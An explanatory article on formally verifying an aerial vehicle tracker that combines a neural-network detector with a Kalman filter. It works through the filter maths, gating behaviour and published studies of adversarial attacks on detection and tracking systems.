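# Formal verification of a vehicle tracker that combines a neural network with a Kalman filter

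## What does it mean to verify a tracker that sees through a neural network?

Vehicle tracking means estimating a vehicle's position and speed from a series of imperfect measurements. When the measurements come from video, a neural network often classifies small pieces of each frame and reports the positions where it detects a vehicle. These positions are called detections. A Kalman filter, an algorithm Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, then turns the detections into a track, which is a sequence of position estimates over time.

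An engineer has very different grounds for confidence in the Kalman filter and the neural network. The filter can be written in a few lines of algebra, and its behaviour under its own assumptions is well understood. The network consists of a great many numbers set by training, and a small deliberate change to an image can flip its answer. Engineers have long used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated property, on conventional hardware and software. It is much less clear what formal verification can prove about a network and a filter working together.

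The main line of work on this comes from a group centred on the University of Liverpool and concerns one tracker, which follows a ground vehicle through wide-area aerial video. It began with a testing study at the robotics conference ICRA, *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) followed with the first verification paper, *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics*, at IROS, another robotics conference, and presented it as the first study of the verification problem for systems of this kind. An extended version, *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), circulated as a preprint from 2020 and went through several revisions. The journal *Neurocomputing* published it under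 the same title in April 2024 (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

### How a network classifies a patch, and how it goes wrong

A convolutional neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so one kernel might give large values along bright edges and another at dark corners. A simple non-linear step follows, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the grids that the first one produced, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layers turn the results into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly.

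In symbols, the network $N$ maps an input $x$ to a probability distribution over labels, and the classification is the most probable one:

$$f_N(x) = \arg\max_y \,(N(x))_y$$

In the aerial tracker, the network takes a window of 21 by 21 pixels, cut from the current frame and the three before it, and labels it as showing a moving object or not. Each input is therefore a list of 1,764 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 1,764 dimensions. A border in this space separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. The training examples occupy a tiny part of the space, and the border can pass surprisingly close to an input that any person would label without hesitation.

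An adversarial example is a point just across that border. Sun and colleagues define it as follows. Take an input $x_1$ that the network labels correctly. Another input $x_2$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x_1) \ne f_N(x_2)$$

The first condition confines $x_2$ to a "norm ball" of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_1$. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance. With $p=2$ it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single number. "A small change" has no definite meaning until we specify the norm. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and all 1,764 numbers change by 0.01. The largest single change is 0.01, which nobody would notice, and the Euclidean distance is 0.42. Changing just one pixel by 0.42 gives the same Euclidean distance but leaves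 a visible speck.

Such failures also occur outside laboratory benchmark images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs.

One can also look for the nearest adversarial example and record its distance from the original patch, instead of fixing $\epsilon$ and searching inside the ball. That distance is the smallest change that fools the network on that patch. The sum of these distances over all the patches an attacker must alter to force a given track is the attack cost, which the papers call "payoff".

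### What the Kalman filter does with a detection

The filter assumes that the vehicle's state (its position and velocity) is multiplied by a known matrix $F$ from one frame to the next, with random noise of covariance $Q$ added. A measurement $z$ gives part of the state, here the position, through a matrix $H$, with noise of covariance $R$. The filter carries forward an estimate $s$ of the state and a covariance matrix $P$ that describes how uncertain the estimate is. The diagonal of $P$ holds the variance of each component, and the other entries describe how the components' errors are correlated, since overestimating speed, for instance, soon leads to overestimating distance travelled.

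Each frame brings two steps. The filter first predicts:

$$\hat{s}_k = F s_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{P}_k = F P_{k-1} F^\top + Q$$

The estimate moves along as the motion model dictates, and the noise term $Q$ adds to the uncertainty. Then, if there is a measurement, the filter updates:

$$y_k = z_k - H\hat{s}_k, \qquad S_k = H\hat{P}_k H^\top + R, \qquad K_k = \hat{P}_k H^\top S_k^{-1}$$

$$s_k = \hat{s}_k + K_k y_k, \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\hat{P}_k$$

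The innovation $y_k$ is the gap between the measured position and the predicted one, and $S_k$ is the covariance of that gap. The gain $K_k$ sets how much of the gap the filter corrects, and it is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement.

*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves along a line at about 4 metres per second and gets a position reading every half second. The starting estimate is position 0 and speed 4, each with variance 1. The process noise has variance 0.01 in each component, and the measurement noise has variance 0.04. The filter predicts position 2 for the first reading, but the reading is 1.8, an innovation of −0.2. The gain for position is 0.97, so the estimate moves nearly all the way to the reading, and the position variance drops from 1.26 to 0.04. The speed estimate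 also falls slightly, to 3.92, even though speed wasn't measured directly, because the off-diagonal entries of $P$ link it to position.

Suppose the second reading never arrives. The filter skips the update and keeps its prediction, and by the time of the third reading the variance of the predicted position has risen to 0.91, instead of the 0.16 it would have been with the second reading. An attacker who makes a vehicle undetectable has the same effect: without measurements, the filter runs on its motion model alone and its uncertainty grows.

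A wrong measurement has a different effect. If the second reading came from another robot one metre further along, the position estimate would be 0.87 metres further along and the speed estimate 1.37 metres per second higher. The covariance would still shrink exactly as it does after a correct reading, because $z_k$ does not appear in the formula for $P_k$. The filter's measure of uncertainty therefore depends on whether a measurement arrived, but not on whether it came from the right robot.

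Chiani and colleagues show that the Kalman filter gives the best linear unbiased estimate of the state if the noise has mean zero and a known covariance, even when the noise is not normally distributed. If someone chooses which detections to remove, the resulting errors need not average to zero, so this guarantee may not hold.

### Testing and verification

Sun and colleagues used DeepConcolic to test whether tampering can mislead the tracker. The tool generates test inputs for a network and measures how thoroughly they exercise its internal parts. Such testing finds real faults, and coverage measures give some idea of when to stop. But it only samples behaviours, so even after a thousand failed attacks, the next one could succeed. Sun and colleagues say that their tests, like tests of ordinary software, can raise confidence in a network but can't provide a guarantee.

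Formal verification aims to cover every behaviour of a system, so it needs a mathematical model of the system and a precisely worded property. If the system has finitely many possible behaviours, the verifier can in principle check them all. A norm ball contains far too many images to check individually, so tools for networks commonly pass the whole ball through the layers at once and compute a region that contains every output the network could give for those images. If the entire region lies on the "vehicle" side of the border, the ball contains no adversarial example.

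When the property fails, a verifier should return a counterexample, a concrete behaviour that breaks it. For a classifier, this is an altered patch. For the tracker, it is an attacked track (the track that results when an attacker suppresses chosen detections) that violates the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the system. The yearly competition for network verifiers bases its rules on this, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The true answer to a problem is generally unknown in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation is judged correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample.

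A verdict that the property holds cannot be checked as quickly, so one has to rely on the method behind it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Suppose the property requires the probability of "vehicle" to stay above 0.5 throughout a ball of images, and the true range there is 0.55 to 0.80. A verifier that computes a wider range, say 0.45 to 0.90, cannot confirm the property, although it is true. The verifier is still sound, because a range that is too wide still includes any value that would violate the property. To be complete, it would have to refine the range until it could decide, for instance by cutting the ball into smaller pieces and computing a range for each.

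More precise analysis takes more computing time, so tools tend to offer both exact and approximate modes. *NNV* (Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a verification tool whose exact analysis is sound and complete and whose approximate analysis is only sound. In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty, so an unsound answer is far worse for a tool's score than no answer. Even for networks on their own, Kaulen and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

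However good the verifier is, its proof applies only to the model. If the real tracker or a real attacker can do something the model leaves out, the proof does not cover it. Huang and colleagues model the tracker as a labelled transition system, a set of states with permitted steps between them, in which each state is a pair of estimate and covariance. Soundness in their setting depends on whether those steps include everything an attacker could bring about, and on whether the search visits them all.

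### Two kinds of closed loop

A system runs in closed loop when its output affects its later input. In this field, the phrase covers two rather different situations that are easy to confuse.

The loop in the tracker arises from how the filter chooses a detection. A frame may contain many vehicles, but the filter needs one position as its measurement. It takes the detection nearest to its predicted position, provided that this detection lies inside the gate, the region around the prediction within which the filter may accept a detection. The prediction is computed from the previous estimate, which depended on the detection accepted one frame earlier. If an attacker hides the target for one frame and the filter accepts a neighbouring car instead, the next prediction starts from the wrong position and the gate moves with it. A single error can therefore change which errors are possible later,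 although nothing the tracker computes changes the video.

In a control system, the output also moves the vehicle. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a tool description that distinguishes open-loop verification, which examines a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, where the network controls something, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance over a period of time. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) is about a robot whose network turns images from a laser scanner into steering commands. Each command moves the robot and so changes the next image, which means a verifier has to model the robot's motion and scanner as well as the network.

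The verifier does not have to do that work for the tracker. The tracker's frames exist beforehand and each contains a limited number of detections, so the filter could follow only finitely many tracks over a short attack. This makes an exhaustive search feasible, but it is also a reason to be cautious about applying the results to a vehicle that steers by its own estimate.

An exhaustive search needs a definite target. In the first verification paper, Huang and colleagues assumed that an adversary could attack the network to some extent without being noticed, and asked whether the estimator would still work with only a minor loss of precision. The extended paper splits this question into robustness, roughly how much tampering it takes to push the track too far off course, and resilience, which concerns whether the track recovers afterwards. The filter may coast through one missing detection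 without harm, but several in a row may leave it following another car, and an attacker has to alter pixels to remove each detection. Both papers therefore examine how much image tampering it takes to make the tracker lose its vehicle.

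## How does the aerial vehicle tracker get from pixels to a track?

The tracker works on wide-area motion imagery, which is aerial video that covers a whole district but at only about one frame per second. The case study uses a single public recording, the WPAFB 2009 dataset, named after Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Six cameras on the aircraft covered about 35 square kilometres, and each published frame combines their images. The recording has 1,025 frames at 1.25 frames per second, or nearly 14 minutes, with 512 frames for training and 513 for testing. Annotators marked the vehicles and their trajectories by hand, so researchers can compare a computed track with the true one.

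The vehicles are tiny. At full resolution, according to *ClusterNet* (2017), a pixel covers about a quarter of a metre, an average vehicle measures 9 by 18 pixels, and a frame contains well over two thousand vehicles. The Liverpool group chose a smaller version of the images, 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, in which most vehicles fit inside a 10 by 10 square. A pixel then covers roughly half a metre, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 22 pixels between frames, which is more than twice its own length. (These conversions, and the later ones between pixels and metres, are the author's arithmetic.)

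A grey smudge of this size looks much like a roof fitting or a patch of road, so the detector searches for movement instead. Zhou and Maskell designed this detector in *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery (WAMI)* (2019), and the verification papers later adopted it. This approach is still common. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) notes that methods for such video rely on motion rather than appearance, and reveal little about what a moving object is apart from its estimated size.

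### Finding what has moved

The camera moves with the aircraft, so a fixed spot on the ground appears at a different pixel in each frame. The system therefore begins with image registration, which aligns earlier frames with the current one. It finds distinctive points, such as corners, in two frames and pairs those whose surroundings look alike. From these pairs it computes a projective transformation, a 3 by 3 matrix that maps positions in one frame to positions in the other. Some pairs will be wrong, so the system uses RANSAC, an algorithm that fits the transformation to small random samples of pairs and keeps the version that fits the most pairs overall. The system computes only one new registration per frame, because it can align the older frames by multiplying the new matrix by the old ones.

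A projective transformation can align images of a flat scene exactly, but buildings and trees stand above the ground, so they still appear to shift after alignment as the aircraft moves. This effect is called parallax.

Next, the system builds a picture of the background from the last four or five aligned frames. Sun and colleagues describe it as the median of those frames at each pixel, but the formula in their paper, and again in the extended paper by Huang and colleagues, is an average. This is probably a slip, since Zhou and Maskell also describe a median. If a car 40 grey levels brighter than the road covers a pixel in one frame out of five, it raises the average at that pixel by 8 grey levels but doesn't affect the median.

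The system then subtracts the background $I^{bg}$ from the current frame $\alpha$ and keeps every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$|I^{bg}(x,y) - \alpha(x,y)| > \delta$$

Neighbouring pixels that pass this test form blobs, and a clean-up step deletes the smallest specks. Zhou and Maskell set the threshold very low, at 8 grey levels for the full images and 5 for smaller areas, to avoid missing faint vehicles. This produces a great many false alarms from parallax, changes of light and imperfect alignment. The neural networks are then used mainly to discard most of the blobs.

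### What the two networks do

In Zhou and Maskell's design, the system divides the image into cells of 5 by 5 pixels. For each cell that contains part of a blob, the first network receives a window of 21 by 21 pixels, centred on that cell, from the current frame and the three before it. The earlier frames help because a moving vehicle leaves a pattern over time, such as road, then vehicle, then road again, whereas a misaligned roof edge usually doesn't. Three earlier frames are enough because a vehicle rarely takes longer than that to cross the window.

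Zhou and Maskell trained this network on the first 300 frames of the training video, using 500,000 windows that contained a moving vehicle and 2,000,000 that did not. A window counted as positive if its centre lay within 6 pixels of a marked vehicle, and as negative if it lay at least 15 pixels from all of them. Because real frames contain a much larger share of negatives than the training set did, Zhou and Maskell tuned the acceptance threshold separately and chose 0.8. The verification papers instead describe the network as returning whichever label is more probable. This difference could matter to an attacker, because a vehicle with a score of 0.7 would be rejected at the 0.8 threshold but accepted if the network returned the more probable label.

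An accepted blob of about the right size becomes a detection. Often, however, several blobs belong to one vehicle, or one blob covers several vehicles. If a blob is very close to another, or is larger than 20 by 20 pixels, the system passes the area to a second network, a regression network that estimates where the vehicles are. This network takes a window of 45 by 45 pixels, again over four frames, and returns a grid of 15 by 15 values, each representing a square of 3 by 3 pixels. The system reports a vehicle wherever a value exceeds both a threshold and all the neighbouring values. Zhou and Maskell shifted the training windows at random by up to 8 pixels in each direction so that the network would not learn that there is always a vehicle in the middle.

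The output for a frame is a list of positions that doesn't identify the vehicles, so the filter can use only position to determine whether a detection belongs to its target.

### How often the detector misses a vehicle without any attack

Zhou and Maskell count a detection as correct if it lies within 10 pixels of a marked vehicle. The detector found 89.1% of the moving vehicles in the full test images, so it missed about one in nine even with nobody interfering. In six smaller areas, it found between 92.5% and 95.8%. About 6% of its detections did not match a marked vehicle.

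These figures exclude vehicles that moved less than 0.8 metres between frames, which make up about three fifths of the annotations in the test video and which the detector isn't meant to find. A car that stops at a traffic light soon becomes part of the median background and is no longer detected. Zhou and Maskell attribute the remaining misses mainly to background subtraction, which overlooks some moving vehicles, such as slow ones that resemble the road. These misses probably occur in consecutive frames, because a car that is slow and grey in one frame tends to be slow and grey in the next.

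Later systems try to fill such gaps. Sommer (2021), in *Appearance and Motion Based Persistent Multiple Object Tracking*, recorded new video sharp enough for a network to recognise vehicles by appearance, and combined this with motion detection to recover vehicles that were in shadow or partly hidden. Motorcu (2021), in *HM-Net*, replaced background subtraction with a single network that both detects and tracks, and reported a detection F1 score (which accounts for both missed vehicles and false alarms) of 96.2% on the WPAFB data. That network reuses its own earlier detections as an input, which can cause a surge of false detections. The verification work concerns the older pipeline, where detection and tracking are separate and only the filter has a memory of the track.

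### The filter's settings

The case study follows one vehicle with one Kalman filter, whereas Zhou and Maskell followed many vehicles at once with a multi-target filter. An operator supplies a starting position, and the filter starts with a velocity of zero. Its initial uncertainty is large, with standard deviations on each axis of 30 pixels for position and 20 pixels per frame for velocity. Sun and colleagues point out that the starting position need not be exactly on a vehicle, because the filter will start tracking one nearby. To follow a particular vehicle, the operator can enter a velocity and reduce the initial uncertainty.

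The motion model assumes nearly constant velocity: the next position is the current position plus the velocity, and the velocity stays the same apart from noise. With time counted in frames, the matrices of the filter for one axis are

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=3^2\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad R=5^2$$

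The 3 in $Q$ sets the process noise, which allows the velocity to change by about 3 pixels per frame from one frame to the next. The 5 in $R$ sets the measurement noise, the expected error in a detection, to about 5 pixels. The horizontal and vertical axes have the same settings and do not affect each other. The system also corrects the estimated position for camera motion, using the matrix from image registration. It does not correct the velocity, because the effect is small and the process noise should absorb it.

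### Choosing a detection

To check whether the nearest detection lies inside the gate, the system computes the Mahalanobis distance between the detection $z_k$ and the prediction $H\hat{s}_k$, which may be at most 2:

$$D_k=\sqrt{(z_k-H\hat{s}_k)^\top S_k^{-1}(z_k-H\hat{s}_k)}\;\le\;2$$

Dividing by the innovation covariance $S_k$ converts a distance in pixels into a number of standard deviations. Because both axes have the same settings, the gate in this tracker is a circle around the predicted position, with a radius of two standard deviations. A 30-pixel gap can therefore fall inside the gate while the filter's uncertainty is high, but far outside it once the filter has settled.

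Huang and colleagues also describe the gate as a limit on ordinary distance that depends on the trace of the position covariance. That trace is in squared pixels, so it can't serve as a limit in pixels without some conversion. They give a specific numerical limit only for the Mahalanobis version.

Two standard deviations is a fairly tight limit. A normally distributed error in two dimensions has a $1-e^{-2}$, or about 86.5%, chance of falling within that radius. The gate would therefore reject more than one correct detection in eight even if every noise setting were exactly right (author's arithmetic).

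If no detection lies inside the gate, the filter skips its update, and its growing uncertainty widens the next gate. To keep the gate from becoming too large, the system stops tracking when the trace of the covariance matrix exceeds a preset value.

Widening the search after a miss is sensible because the target could be farther from its predicted position. Some trackers widen it by a fixed rule. *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* (2026) describes one whose gate is 5 pixels, plus 2 pixels for each consecutive frame in which it misses an object. In the Kalman filter, the growth depends on how uncertain the velocity estimate is, and that uncertainty is large early in a track.

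### What one missed detection can do

The published settings are enough to calculate the gate's size along one axis. All figures in this example are the author's calculations.

The initial variances are 900 for position ($30^2$) and 400 for velocity ($20^2$). The first prediction adds them together, along with 3 from the process noise, which gives a position variance of 1,303. Adding the measurement variance of 25 gives $S=1{,}328$, so the gate has a radius of $2\sqrt{1{,}328}$, about 73 pixels. Suppose the filter accepts a detection. The position variance falls to about 25, but the velocity variance only falls to 286, because one detection gives little information about speed. The covariance between position and velocity is now 7.6. For the next frame,

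$$\hat{P}_{\text{position}} = 24.5 + 2(7.6) + 285.8 + 3 \approx 329, \qquad \text{gate} = 2\sqrt{329+25}\approx 38 \text{ pixels}$$

If the filter accepts a detection in this frame too, the next prediction has a variance of about 112 and the gate narrows to 23 pixels. If it accepts none, the variance rises to about 1,222 and the gate widens to 71 pixels, about 35 metres. Compared with an accepted detection, one missed detection makes the gate's radius three times as large and the search area about nine times as large.

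A wide gate does no harm if the target is the nearest detection when it reappears, since the filter takes the nearest one. But the prediction may have drifted while the target was undetected, leaving another car closer to it. Suppose the target drives at 22 pixels per frame, and another car follows 56 pixels (28 metres) behind at the same speed. The filter starts at the target's exact position with a velocity of zero. The detector misses the target only in the second frame, and the other detections are exact. Positions and gates are in pixels.

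| Frame | Predicted position | Gate | Target | Following car | Detection accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73 | 22 | −34 | target |
| 2 | 28 | 38 | 44 (missed) | −12 | none |
| 3 | 35 | 71 | 66 | 10 | following car |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 88 | 32 | none |

After the first frame, the filter estimates a velocity of only 7 pixels per frame, because its estimate started at zero and has been updated with only one detection. In the second frame, the following car is 40 pixels from the prediction, just outside the gate. By the third frame, the prediction is 31 pixels behind the target but only 25 pixels ahead of the following car. Both cars are inside the gate, which has widened, and the filter selects the following car because it is closer, even though the target is visible again. That detection lies behind the prediction, so the estimated velocity turns negative. The gate also shrinks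 to 19 pixels, as it would after a correct detection, and in the fourth frame it contains neither car.

If the detector had found the target in the second frame, the filter would have predicted position 63 in the third. The target would have been 3 pixels from that prediction, and the following car would have been well outside a 23-pixel gate.

An established track is harder to disrupt in this way. After a long run of accepted detections, the predicted position variance settles at about 50 and the gate at about 17 pixels. One miss widens the gate to 25 pixels, two in a row to 34, and three to 45. An established track also has a good velocity estimate, so a target that reappears after one frame should be close to the prediction. The greater risk comes during the missed frame. Seventeen pixels is nearly 9 metres, and a traffic lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so a car alongside the target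 may already be inside the gate. If the target's own detection is missing, that car's detection can become the nearest to the prediction, and the filter will accept it immediately.

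## Does fooling the neural network always fool the tracker?

A missed detection may do no harm, or it may leave the filter tracking a neighbouring car. The damage from fooling the network therefore depends on the traffic and the filter's current estimates as well as the network itself.

### Testing the tracker with altered frames

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether the rest of the tracker could compensate for faults in the networks, and whether the combined system behaved in ways that testing the networks alone would not reveal. They generated the altered images with DeepConcolic. "Concolic" blends "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool runs the network on an actual input, then analyses the network symbolically to find a changed input that would test something the earlier tests had missed.

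A coverage measure adapted from MC/DC guides this search. MC/DC, which the aviation software standard DO-178C recommends, requires tests to show that each condition in a program can affect the decision that depends on it. In the version for neural networks, groups of neurons in one layer are the conditions and groups in the next layer are the decisions. A set of tests could therefore score well and still miss most of the filter's possible behavior, which also depends on which frames the attacker alters and which cars are nearby.

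The attacker in this study can intercept the images before they reach the networks. Sun and colleagues noticed that the tracker was more sensitive to several missed detections in a row, so they altered one to four consecutive frames in each test. The alterations began between frame 5 and frame 20, on tracks of up to 30 frames.

Some of the attacked tracks veered away from the original. Others left it for a while and then rejoined it, even though the network had failed just as the attacker intended. Which frames were altered also mattered. On one track, altering frames 5 and 6 did more damage than altering frames 11 and 12. On another, altering only frames 9 and 10 pushed the track further off course than altering frame 11 as well. Sun and colleagues attribute this last result to uncertainty from the parts of the system other than the networks.

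These are individual tracks drawn on the images. Sun and colleagues do not report in what share of their tests the tracker lost the vehicle, so the study shows that each of these outcomes can happen but not how often.

### Why some errors wear off and others last

Huang and colleagues later examined one recovery more closely. At step 8 of a track, an attack with a cost of 6.49 made the filter accept a car in the opposite lane, but by step 12 the track was back on the target. They explain that one wrong detection could not reverse the filter's velocity estimate, so the next prediction still moved forward with the target while the oncoming car drove out of the gate. They add that the gate widens when it is empty, which makes it easier to pick up the target again.

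The size of these effects can be calculated from the filter's published settings. (The figures in this example and the next two are the author's calculations, for an established track, exact detections and cars at steady speeds.) The filter corrects its position by about 67% of the innovation and its velocity by about 35%. The gate has a radius of 17 pixels, so one wrong detection can shift the position estimate by at most 12 pixels and the velocity estimate by at most 6 pixels per frame. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 22 pixels per frame, so the filter still estimates that it is moving forward. An oncoming car at the same speed will be about 44 pixels from the next prediction, far outside the gate, while the target will be at most 17.5 pixels from that prediction. In that worst case the target is just outside the gate, and the filter skips an update. The gate then widens to 25 pixels,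 and the target, now 23.5 pixels from the prediction, is inside it again.

A single fooled frame can cause a lasting error, however, if the other car is travelling in the same direction as the target. Suppose it drives 14 pixels (7 metres) to one side at the same speed, and the attacker hides the target for one frame. The filter accepts the neighbour's detection. Its position estimate moves 9 pixels sideways, and its velocity estimate gains a sideways drift of 5 pixels per frame. The next prediction therefore lands 14 pixels from the target, almost exactly on the neighbour. Both cars are now visible, but the filter takes the nearer detection and keeps following the wrong car.

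This example also shows how a longer attack can do less damage. Suppose the attacker also alters the second frame, hiding the detection the filter would use next, which is now the neighbour's. The target is still inside the gate, so the filter accepts the target's detection instead, and the following prediction is 5 pixels from the target and 9 from the neighbour. The filter stays on the target, so the second alteration has undone the first, and an attacker who planned ahead would have stopped after the first frame. Something similar may explain why altering three frames did less damage than altering two, although Sun and colleagues do not trace the cause.

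The difference between frames 5–6 and frames 11–12 seems more likely to come from the positions of other cars at those moments than from the filter's large initial uncertainty. With the published settings, an undisturbed gate has already shrunk to about 18 pixels by the fifth frame, and the velocity estimate has also settled.

Huang and colleagues also compared two attacks on the same scene, at steps 5 and 6. In the first, the attacker hid the three detections nearest to the prediction, which took an effort of 10.47. In the second, the attacker hid a fourth as well, which raised the effort to 20.58 and left the filter with the most distant detection in the gate. The second attack moved the track only slightly farther from the original, but they gave no figure for the difference.

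They take this as evidence of robustness. It also shows that the size of the image change needed to hide a detection depends on how far the image patch is from the network's decision boundary, whereas the resulting tracking error depends on where the next car is. Doubling the change may only move the track to a car a few metres further away.

Huang and colleagues point out that the gate limits how far even an attacker with unlimited resources can shift the estimate in one step. But the gate moves with the estimate, so it does not limit the total shift over the whole track. In another of their examples, the deviation stayed below a set threshold at every step but was still growing at the end of the run.

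### Attacks that last longer or aim at the filter

Research on self-driving cars has measured how often attacks succeed. These cars usually track many objects at once, with a separate Kalman filter for each object and rules for starting and deleting tracks. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used a setting recommended for video at 30 frames per second, in which the tracker starts a track after 6 consecutive detections and deletes it after 60 frames without a detection.

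With this setting, an attacker who only erases an object from the detector's output has to keep it hidden for 60 frames, or two seconds, to be sure of removing its track. Jia and colleagues equate this with a success rate of at least 98% per frame, which no existing attack had reached. But if each frame were independent, even an attack that worked 59 times out of 60 would hide the object throughout a given stretch of 60 frames only about 36% of the time (author's arithmetic). Shorter erasures still succeeded in up to about 25% of cases, because the vehicle's heading could change while the object was hidden, and the object then reappeared too far from its predicted position.

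Jia and colleagues then designed an attack on the tracker, called tracker hijacking. The altered image makes the detector miss the object at its true position and report it slightly to one side. The false position is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, so the filter estimates a false velocity. By the time the attack stops, the track has moved too far from the object for the tracker to match them. The attack worked in nearly 100% of cases with three altered frames. With one, it worked in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's measurement noise setting.

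They tested this on 20 clips picked by hand from a random sample of 100, and altered recorded video rather than objects on a road. The near-certain success on those clips may therefore not hold in traffic. But the tracker's own logic contributed to the failure, because the filter can't distinguish a false change in position from a real one. In the aerial tracker, an attacker can get a similar effect without inventing a detection if a neighbouring car is in the right place.

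This makes it risky to dismiss short attacks. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) relied on Jia and colleagues to argue that adversarial images which fool a detector only briefly have limited effects on tracking. Their proposed alarm therefore counts an attack as valid only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps an unmatched track. That condition is reasonable for erasures, but a three-frame hijack would end long before meeting it.

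A sustained attack does not need to be aimed so carefully. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked whether conventional components such as the Kalman filter could reduce the effect of attacks on a detector. They combined two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, with four trackers and ran them on simulated driving video from seven maps. The attack altered 300 consecutive frames on each map and made the detectors report many objects that weren't there.

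They scored the results with HOTA, which combines how well a system detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3, the score fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. With either detector, the four trackers scored within about two points of one another under attack, so the choice of detector made much more difference than the choice of tracker. But false detections lower HOTA directly, so some of the fall would have occurred even if every genuine track had survived. Tracking was largely unaffected in the first frames, before many false detections had appeared.

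Wu and colleagues also tried a single alteration that an attacker could apply to every frame. It was generally less effective, partly because many of the false objects were labelled as birds or chairs, which a vehicle tracker would often filter out.

Other recent work targets a tracker's memory of which object is which. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) is about physical attacks that transfer one object's identity to another. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) is about trackers that carry a learned internal state from frame to frame.

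### When a tracking error causes an accident

A tracking error may still be harmless if it comes too early or too late to affect the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this with stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed altered signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often various detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator with a Kalman filter tracker, a route planner and brakes.

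The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates between 5% and 71% against the detector alone. None made the car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour in any setting where the car stopped properly without an attack. The attacks worked best at long range, and the detector found the sign again in time for the tracker to register it and the car to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which losing the sign would matter. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The table shows the results for three detectors, with ten simulated runs at each speed.

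| Detector | Signs missed, original attack | Signs missed, redesigned attack | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The original attack on YOLOv2 caused a higher rate of misses than the redesigned attack on YOLOv5, but it caused no violations. The 71% miss rate is also misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Without an attack, the average miss rate was already 66% (author's arithmetic).

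Whether the original attacks were harmless also depended on the tracker's settings and how hard the car braked. When Wang and colleagues varied both, the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour caused violations in 18% of runs on average. Under one pair of tracker settings, the rate was 50% with gentle braking and zero with hard braking.

Their simulation may make the tracker look safer than it is. It dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance, but real misses tend to come in runs, as with the aerial detector. The tracker deletes a track after a run of misses. At a miss rate of 60%, the probability of six independent misses in a row is about 5% (author's arithmetic), and such runs become more common if the misses cluster.

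An attacker can also manipulate the filter in advance. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that combines camera and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead and warns the driver of a likely collision. The simulated attacker changed the camera's distance and speed measurements but not the radar's.

In one scenario, a car approaches a slower one, and the system normally warns the driver just in time. Delaying the warning by half a second, or ten time steps, is enough to cause a crash. An attacker who began tampering only when the warning was due failed to suppress it in one of the ten steps. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, the attacker suppressed it in all ten. In the other scenario, the attacker tried to trigger a false warning to make the driver brake and be hit from behind. This worked with the same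 preparation but not without it. The filter blends each new measurement with its earlier estimate, which dampens sudden changes but also carries earlier tampering forward.

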